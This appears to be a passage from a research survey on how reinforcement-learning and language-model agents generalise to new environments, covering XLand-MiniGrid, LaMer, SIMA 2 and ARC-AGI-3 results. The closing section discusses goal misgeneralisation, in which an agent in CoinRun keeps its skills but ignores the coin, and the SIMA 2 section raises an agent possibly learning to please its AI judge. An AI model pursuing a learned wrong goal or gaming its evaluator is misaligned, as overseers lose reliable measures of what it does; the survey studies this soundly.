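### What later work has confirmed

DeepMind did not release XLand, so Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built a simpler, open version called *XLand-MiniGrid*. It recreates XLand's system of goals and production rules in a two-dimensional grid and can run millions of steps per second, which makes very long training practical.

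The researchers trained an RL² agent and gave it 25 trials on each test task. Its results were far from optimal, especially on the harder tasks. On the most varied set of tasks, it still performed poorly after a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had. When the researchers left some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those goals, even in the simplest set of tasks.

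This was not a full test of AdA's method, because the agent could not see its goal and had a plain recurrent memory, which had also adapted poorly in DeepMind's comparison. The results still show that a huge amount of varied experience is not enough by itself. The experiment also tested agents on new types of goal, while AdA's 1,000 generated tasks contained only new combinations of goals and rules.

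In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) used the grid version to test whether agents could learn to adapt from recordings. They recorded PPO agents learning nearly 29,000 tasks over about 113 billion steps, then trained new agents on the recordings using the two methods described earlier, Algorithm Distillation and DPT.

On unseen tasks, Algorithm Distillation raised its average return only from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes, while the recorded agents had finished at about 0.9 on their own tasks. It also struggled with training tasks that had many rules, so it had not fully learned from its data. DPT failed to adapt even on the simplest tasks, which the researchers link to its difficulty with environments where important information is hidden. Many of the recordings also started with already fairly skilled agents, which may have made it harder to learn how to improve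 from a low level.

Neither project reproduced AdA's rapid adaptation, but neither tried its full combination of a Transformer, live practice, selected tasks and distillation. The 2026 ColorGrid results are consistent with AdA's improvement with more worlds and games. *Vintix II* has since used DPT successfully on many control tasks.

Google DeepMind's later agent SIMA 2 uses Gemini, the company's language model. It can navigate and solve problems in several 3D worlds, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. The games researcher Julian Togelius called the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play multiple games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode". Gemini gives SIMA 2 a source of knowledge that AdA lacked, since AdA had to learn everything from playing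 in XLand.

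## Does reinforcement learning help language-model agents in new environments?

Pretraining on a vast amount of text gives a language model a head start in reinforcement learning. If a prompt describes a kitchen and asks for a hot egg, the model may already look for the fridge and then the microwave. Reinforcement learning can then improve a policy that sometimes works instead of building one from nothing.

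### How the training works

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used a typical procedure:

1. The harness, meaning the software around the model, gives the model a task in words and a description of the current situation.
2. The model writes some reasoning, followed by an action such as a search query or "open fridge".
3. The environment carries out the action and returns more text, which the harness adds to the model's input.
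4. This continues until the model finishes the task or runs out of turns. The environment then gives a score between 0 and 1.
5. The model makes eight attempts at the same task, and the learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights by comparing the scores.

The algorithm, GRPO, calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

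Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. GRPO uses the group's average in place of PPO's value estimates.

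If all eight attempts fail, their equal scores give the algorithm no information about which actions were better. Pretraining makes this less likely. A language model with random weights would write gibberish and almost never complete a task. Before the experiment's reinforcement learning, the larger pretrained model already completed about 27% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. If all tasks were equally hard, at least one attempt in a group of eight would succeed 92% of the time.

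### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

Xi and colleagues used five text environments. The agent buys products from a simulated shopping site in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and follows instructions in a small grid world in BabyAI. For each environment, the researchers trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested every copy in all five. The scores are out of 100.

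| Training environment | 7B: score there before and after | 7B: gain there | 7B: average change elsewhere | 3B: gain there | 3B: average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 → 86.5 | +57.9 | +4.8 | +72.6 | +6.3 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 → 46.1 | +14.9 | +5.9 | +18.1 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 → 80.9 | +47.3 | +6.7 | +59.4 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 → 92.0 | +65.4 | +3.1 | +78.6 | +4.9 |
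| BabyAI | 67.0 → 88.8 | +21.8 | −3.2 | +24.7 | +1.4 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Training it only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, so it had not simply memorised its training tasks. But much of what it learned about using WebShop was of little use in other environments.

The effect of training varies widely between pairs of environments, which the averages don't show. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both environments reward good searching. In one example, the original model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search box and chose an item from the wrong category, while the SearchQA-trained model searched for the key details and found the right product. But the same training lowered the model's ALFWorld score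 from 26.6 to 16.8.

Training on BabyAI gave the worst result, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the interface. BabyAI lists the available actions at every turn and the other environments don't, so the model may depend on the list and fail to produce valid actions without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Adding a list of actions to WebShop would test the idea directly.

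Background knowledge and feedback also seem to matter. Models improved most consistently in TextCraft and BabyAI, which need little outside knowledge. They transferred poorly to SearchQA and ALFWorld, which are strict about answers or commands and give little feedback. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which doesn't tell the agent what to change. After getting a SearchQA question wrong, a model trained on ALFWorld kept repeating almost the same search.

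These are small models from one family, trained with one algorithm at its default settings. The test sets contain 90 to 400 tasks, so a change of two or three points may mean little, but the difference between 41 and 3.4 is far too large to dismiss. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with effective transfer between text environments and between types of task.

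### Training in several environments

A developer who knows which environments an agent will work in can train it in all of them. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually learned the second without getting much worse at the first. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training on BabyAI had damaged the WebShop score, but later WebShop training reversed this and raised it to 83.6. Some pairs worked less well. For example, training on SearchQA after TextCraft lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6.

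The effects on a third environment were harder to predict. Training on either ALFWorld or WebShop alone raised the BabyAI score above its original 67.0, but training on ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7. The order of training also mattered, since a model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. The researchers suggest that the first order works better because it goes from easy to hard.

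Training one model in all five environments in turn worked about as well as training it on a random mixture of them, although long sequences caused some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Each method produced a model that did well in all five, but these results don't show how such a model would do in an environment it wasn't trained in.

### Reinforcement learning or imitation?

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods by training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model under one rule and testing it under another. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each number once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions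 in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

| Test under the new rule | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

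The card scores are percentages of games solved, and the navigation scores are percentages of correct steps. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rule in every case. A likely reason is that copying thousands of answers containing "north" and "east" teaches a model to write those words even when the prompt asks for "left" or "right". Reinforcement learning improved every score, though by only about 3 points in the card game.

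The prompt stated the new rule, so the experiment tested whether the model could apply a rule, which is easier than discovering one in an unfamiliar environment. Reinforcement learning also came after some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

The quality of the training examples may matter as much as the training method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers can reason better than models trained by reinforcement learning. It proposes filtering the examples so that supervised fine-tuning generalises better.

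### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it more likely to use the ones it has. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a puzzle from 2% to 90%. The original model would already have had an 87% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in 100 attempts, so training may have made an existing ability more reliable rather than added a new one. GRPO's formula gives this view some support, because the algorithm can't reward a solution that the model never produces.

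This distinction is less clear in a long task, however, because a model can be capable of every step and still almost never complete the whole task. If it gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Getting the early steps right more often also takes the model to situations it seldom reached before, where it can learn things that its first attempts could not have taught it.

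Reinforcement learning can also narrow what a model tries. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's play became less varied after training on several games. In Sokoban, the best ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm raised success on the first attempt from 6.8% to 41.6%, but two more attempts added only 2.5 percentage points. The untrained model gained 6.1 points from the same two extra attempts, almost doubling its success rate. These results show that a trained agent that fails once is likely to fail again, though three attempts are too few to show whether the untrained model could eventually have found the same solutions.

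### Learning to use a failed attempt

Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this with LaMer, a meta-reinforcement learning method that gives the agent up to three attempts at the same level. After a failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The reflection and the record of play are added to the agent's input for the next attempt, so it adapts without changing its weights, much as an RL² agent does. Training also rewards a reflection if the next attempt goes well.

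If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns from the three attempts, LaMer trains the first attempt to maximise

g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃,

where γ is normally 0.6. Suppose an agent can gamble on a move that wins 40% of the time and teaches it nothing if it fails. Or it can spend the first attempt exploring and then win the second for certain. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts only the current attempt, so gambling is worth 0.4 and exploring 0. Under LaMer's formula, both are worth about 0.6, since a win ends the series. If γ is 0.9, exploring is worth 0.9 and gambling only 0.73.

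The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary algorithm, GiGPO, which trained on the same number of attempts.

| Environment | GiGPO: first attempt | GiGPO: within three | LaMer: first attempt | LaMer: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and WebShop, where some information is hidden, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect from an agent that explores first. In Sokoban, where nothing is hidden, it did no worse on the first attempt. Removing the written reflections and keeping only the record of earlier play lowered success in Sokoban from 55.9% to 34.8%. Keeping only the reflections gave higher scores than keeping both in all three environments, though sometimes only slightly, perhaps because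 a short note is easier to use than a long record.

LaMer also did better on unfamiliar chores in ALFWorld. After training on four other kinds of chore, it succeeded at 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent, and at 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. These figures don't separate first attempts from later ones, so the advantage may come from retrying. The new chores also took place in the same simulated households, and cooling an object is a lot like heating one, which the agents had practised. LaMer takes about twice as long to train because each attempt depends on the one before, so attempts can't run in parallel.

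A related method from 2025, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, applies meta-RL to how a model allocates computation when solving a maths problem. Jiang and colleagues point out that the method covers only single answers, with no feedback from an environment.

### Varying the rules as well as the tasks

LaMer's agents faced new tasks in a familiar environment. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that agents also need training environments with different rules. They distinguish three ways of adding experience. In a simulated kitchen, a developer could record more attempts at heating an egg, add new tasks such as cooling a tomato, or change how the kitchen works. For example, the changed kitchen might have different commands, cupboards whose contents are hidden, or a stove that takes time to warm up. Only changing how the kitchen works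 forces the agent to work out how its surroundings behave.

Environments differ for an agent only if it can observe the difference, so two programs that respond identically to every sequence of actions are the same environment, however different their code. Changing the goals doesn't make a new environment either. The researchers argue for this view rather than testing it, but Xi's results fit it well. Models transferred well from easy tasks to hard ones under the same rules, but poorly to environments with different rules.

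Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, tested whether training on more environments improves performance in new ones. They built 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every increase in the number of training environments improved test performance for all four models. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement must have come from the variety of problems rather than the number available.

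The program also added a harder level to an environment when a model correctly answered at least 90% of its hardest current problems. This worked better than a fixed range of difficulty, even one that covered every level the adaptive version reached. Training on all 400 environments raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six outside reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised the average by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computation.

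*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training a model on 20,000 problems of one type with training it on 20,000 divided among four types of coding exercise. The divided set gave better results on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain. Both experiments show the value of varied problems, but the problems needed only a single answer, so they don't test whether an agent learns to cope with unfamiliar controls or consequences.

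### Environments made automatically

Zeng and colleagues built their environments by hand because language models struggled to write clear instructions, reliable problem generators and checks that worked for every kind of answer. By 2026, however, several projects were generating interactive environments automatically. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) divides the methods into those that write an environment as code and those that simulate it with a neural network.

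*Agent-World* (2026) covers the widest range, from no training environments to 1,978. Over that range, the average score on four tests of tool use, such as working with a database or handling airline bookings, rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came with the first 500 environments. The gains were uneven across tests, with web search rising from 7.0% to 47.0% and accounting for about half of the average gain.

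*EnvFactory* (2026) used far fewer environments. Its models improved on a test of multi-step tool use as the number rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85, and the full set gave better results than larger collections from other projects. This suggests that a small set of carefully checked environments can be more useful than a larger set. The second increase helped less than the first, but it added only 10 environments instead of 25, so it is weak evidence of diminishing returns. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

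Test results are weaker evidence of generalisation when the test environments come from the same generator as the training environments. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), agents that operate apps improved steadily as the training set grew from 240 to 969 synthetic apps, but the 149 test apps in this comparison were also synthetic. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents in synthetic environments, tested them on outside benchmarks, and found improvements at every level of difficulty. The absolute gains were smaller on harder tasks, which the researchers take to mean that success there depends on the model's existing abilities.

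The kind of training environment matters as well as the number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training transferred better from environments that gave the agent a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Realism didn't explain the differences. Sokoban, for example, doesn't resemble office work, but its text descriptions averaged about 3,100 characters and its solutions 44 steps. This is a correlation across a handful of environments, so other differences between them could be responsible.

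### SIMA 2 in unseen video games

In an unfamiliar video game, the agent SIMA 2 has to cope with new graphics, menus and rules at once. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent is a small version of Gemini that sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It first learned to imitate people playing in ten games and research environments, then trained by reinforcement learning in the same environments on tasks with a clear test of success.

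Gemini models without this training completed only 3.2% or 7.0% of tasks in the ten environments, depending on the model's size, so their general knowledge was not enough on its own. SIMA 2's success rate in the same environments was close to that of experienced human players.

The researchers tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft and in ASKA, a Viking survival game, neither of which it had trained on. It beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 managed two. On a selection of the same tasks, people new to the games succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The researchers describe SIMA 2 as approaching the level of a first-time player.

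That comparison is less favourable to SIMA 2 than it sounds. People learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, after which the researchers no longer counted them as beginners. People also tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 failed because it explored badly. Minecraft is also a lenient test, because Gemini was probably trained on a great deal of text about it. ASKA, which came out in 2024, is a better test of unfamiliar situations. The experiments in unseen games also don't separate the effects of Gemini's knowledge, human demonstrations and reinforcement learning, so they are evidence for the combination rather than for reinforcement learning in particular.

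SIMA 2 could also improve by practising in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. Unlike LaMer's reflections, this training changes the model's weights. At first, SIMA 2 reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks, but it eventually did so on all of them. In worlds generated by Genie 3, practising in cities also improved its performance on most tasks in natural landscapes.

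A Gemini model was the judge in these tests as well as in training, so some of the higher scores could reflect an agent that had learned what this judge scores highly. A separate trial in ASKA makes it less likely that this explains all of the improvement. When the researchers guided the agent through the game by hand, the version that had practised got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

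## Have AI agents caught up with people in unfamiliar games?

Judged by the number of moves they need, language-model agents have caught up with people on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark Rodionov used to compare coding agents. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, and six months later another model scored 99.9%.

### Games without instructions

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games avoid words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, collide and fall.

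Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned. A player can also learn the wrong thing from an early level. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that won the first level of one game by treating some objects as boxes it could push. It applied the same theory to the second level and failed.

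Anyone can play the 25 public games, but official scores come from hidden ones. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public set should help less.

Ten members of the public tried each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

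### How the score works

The score compares an agent's actions with those of people who were also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, then

level score = (h / a)².

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions. An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. Official tests stop the agent at 100 actions, five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. An agent that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap.

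Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first five and fails the last scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/21, or about 71%. No game can contribute more than 100%, and the final score is the average over all games.

The baseline for each level is the median among the people who completed it, so 100% is a demanding standard. People who got stuck would score nothing on the level, but they don't affect its baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

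Trying everything also scores poorly under the formula. The winning program in a 2025 preview contest trained a small network by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, then relied on a wide search to find a win by chance. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows the main steps on the semi-private games in 2026. The "standard" harness passes the model's own notes from one move to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long records of play.

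| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The highest scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on the December results, gives their standard scores and confirms that the 100% and the 97.5% came from the adapter. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 presumably did too, because its standard score was 81.2%.

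Progress was uneven across developers. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and the openly available DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a short set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. EMPA and TheoryCoder also win by forming a model of the game and planning with it, but their designers had to build in that strategy.

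### Why keeping earlier reasoning matters

In July, the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, leaving GPT-5.6 Sol with a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

Suppose the model works out on move 12 that a blue tile rotates the piece it is carrying, and plans to visit the tile twice. After the move, the model loses the plan unless it has written it in its notes. It then has to interpret the whole grid again, and may reach a different conclusion. An RL² agent would have a similar problem if someone cleared its memory after each step.

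OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game afresh on every turn. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so we can't tell how much each setting contributed. The company has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize later found a similar difference with GPT-6 Astra, which at the highest reasoning effort scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter.

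The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". There should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping a fuller record of the game, or from reasoning that the model writes in its ordinary replies.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which test was fair. OpenAI argued that the official harness left out settings that its models are trained with and that its own products use. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard method without company-specific settings so that models can be compared fairly. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

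The standard harness is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. A person doesn't forget their plan after every move, and the adapter contains no advice about the games. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. People often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but that difference also includes the effect of changing the harness.

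### What closed the gap?

Both the models and their harnesses improved. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 55 points on the standard harness, and giving Astra the adapter added another 36. We can't use these numbers to divide the progress between model and harness, because the score stops at 100% and a better model may also make better use of its memory.

The effect of the harness is clearest where the model stays the same. These are scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games:

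| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Keeps reasoning and summarises old material | 38.3% |
| Schema, which has the model write and test a program of the game | 95.4% |

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built Schema, a harness that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has the model decide what the objects are, write the rules as a program, check the program against everything it has seen and then plan with it. The score of about 99% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. They also tested on public games, which are easier and which anyone designing a harness can study.

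An agent that succeeds on familiar games can still fail on others. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

The competition is a better test of what a harness can do in new games. Entries run on hidden games without internet access, on limited hardware and within nine hours. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Its earlier entry, "The Duck", had won a prize in June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. The Duck discarded old messages when it ran out of room, but could store information about the game as variables in its running program. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs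 found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and to giving the model the board as an image as well as text.

A similar approach reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test ideas about a game's rules with short sequences of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, so these remain available after older material has dropped out of the model's input. The system does not train any weights on the test games and has no learned exploration policy.

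Unlike a meta-trained agent, the language model here chooses what to try by reasoning about what is still unknown. Reinforcement learning still played some part. One of the two submissions Frieder selected for final scoring switched after six hours to weights trained further by reinforcement learning, and the underlying model's abilities came from its earlier training. Frieder concludes that the performance came from the combination of many choices, not any one component.

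Agents may also have struggled partly because they did not perceive the games clearly. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden games at launch, finished every level of the text versions, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6 could play some games very well from the same grids once it had the Duke harness. But that harness let the model analyse its observations with code, so it may have helped the model perceive the grid as well as remember it. The results from the text games are not conclusive either, because some of the original puzzles were spatial and rewriting them as text may have made them easier in other ways.

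Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models can separate the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and practice on similar games. The foundation had warned that a developer could generate many lookalike games and train on them. It suspected that something similar had happened with its older puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A model trained this way would still need to work out each hidden game, so its score would reflect an ability to adapt. But the score would be weaker evidence of how well the model would do on other kinds of task, just as AdA's success in XLand was limited evidence of how it would do in worlds with different rules.

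Leaked test games are a less likely explanation. The foundation acknowledges a small risk that games in the semi-private set will leak, because it sends them to companies' servers. But small teams with open models scored over 70% on the competition's games, which run offline.

### Fewer moves, but more money

An agent can think for any length of time between moves and try out thousands of moves in a program it has written, and none of this counts as an action. The score therefore measures how well an agent uses its actions in the game itself, not how much work it does in total.

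| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made the test cheaper because the model solved games in fewer actions, and each action requires another model call. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter also used 49% less text and was about 3.7 times as fast.

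The best run still cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, far more than a person. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $13 to $21 per game. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity needed to match a tester's brain power would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

The difference in price may not last. Rodionov's coding agent scored 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 per game, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. That is about what a human tester cost, although the entry is self-reported and the public games are easier. Frieder's system ran for nine hours on a single graphics card, using a 176-billion-parameter model compressed to fit. It scored well below GPT-6 Astra with the adapter, so no system has yet combined low cost with top performance on hidden games.

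### Real time, raw images and open-ended work

ARC-AGI-3 games don't change while the player thinks, and the official harness gives the model the game grid as text. The games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a fixed goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

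Ordinary video games lack some of these simplifications. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) adapted 100 games from the Apple App Store and Steam charts and tested seven models that accept images. On most games, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average. Those models came out before the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is a poor guide to how today's models would do. SIMA 2, which plays in real time from the screen, had come closer to the level of first-time players, but it explored badly.

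More recent models can play some commercial games well. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images, and that it won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. Both games wait for the player to move, and *Pokémon FireRed* is so old and famous that the model's training data probably included a great deal about it. These results show that models can cope with real game screens, but OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison.

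Physical tasks still take agents a long time. In *RoboARC* (2026), where agents solve puzzles that involve moving objects with a robot, no agent solved any trial within five minutes. In the easier of two conditions, GPT-6 Astra solved 21% of its trials within 30 minutes and 68% within two hours. Across the seven agents tested, the success rate was about 52% in that condition and 22% in the harder one. We can't measure the gap between people and agents from these figures because they cover only agents.

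Open-ended work has no level to finish, and the agent has to judge whether its own result is good. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3. This is a harder test than matching a member of the public in a game that nobody has played before, because Epoch's staff are not new to the work.

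## Can an agent keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal?

An agent that scores badly in a new situation may have lost its skills, or it may be using them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose two agents learn to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, and a tester then moves it. One agent gets stuck against a wall. The other finds its way to the top right corner and ignores the cheese. Both score zero, although the second can still solve mazes.

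Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that went to the corner in this way in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent gets a low reward in a new situation because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They argue that this can be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent one may cause.

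To make "appears to pursue" precise, the researchers compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p-agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over possible goals R,

p-device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d), summed over possible fixed rules d.

An agent's path has one probability if it came from a player pursuing some goal, and another if it came from a mechanical rule, such as "turn left at a wall". The agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward is low and the first probability is higher on average.

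The researchers checked the definition in a 20 × 20 grid, using paths they had constructed to imitate each kind of failure. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the player had a goal. For paths that wandered at random because the player knew only one memorised route, it gave 0.07. The calculation is impractical in a complex game, so there the researchers suggested a likely goal for each agent and checked whether its behaviour fitted that goal.

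In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a designer wants an agent to collect a coin, but the agent runs past it to the end of the level. If the designer rewarded reaching the end, the agent receives the full reward, and the mistake is in the reward. The behaviour is goal misgeneralisation if the designer rewarded only collecting the coin, in which case the agent receives nothing.

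### The moved coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right end of every level. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and got to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

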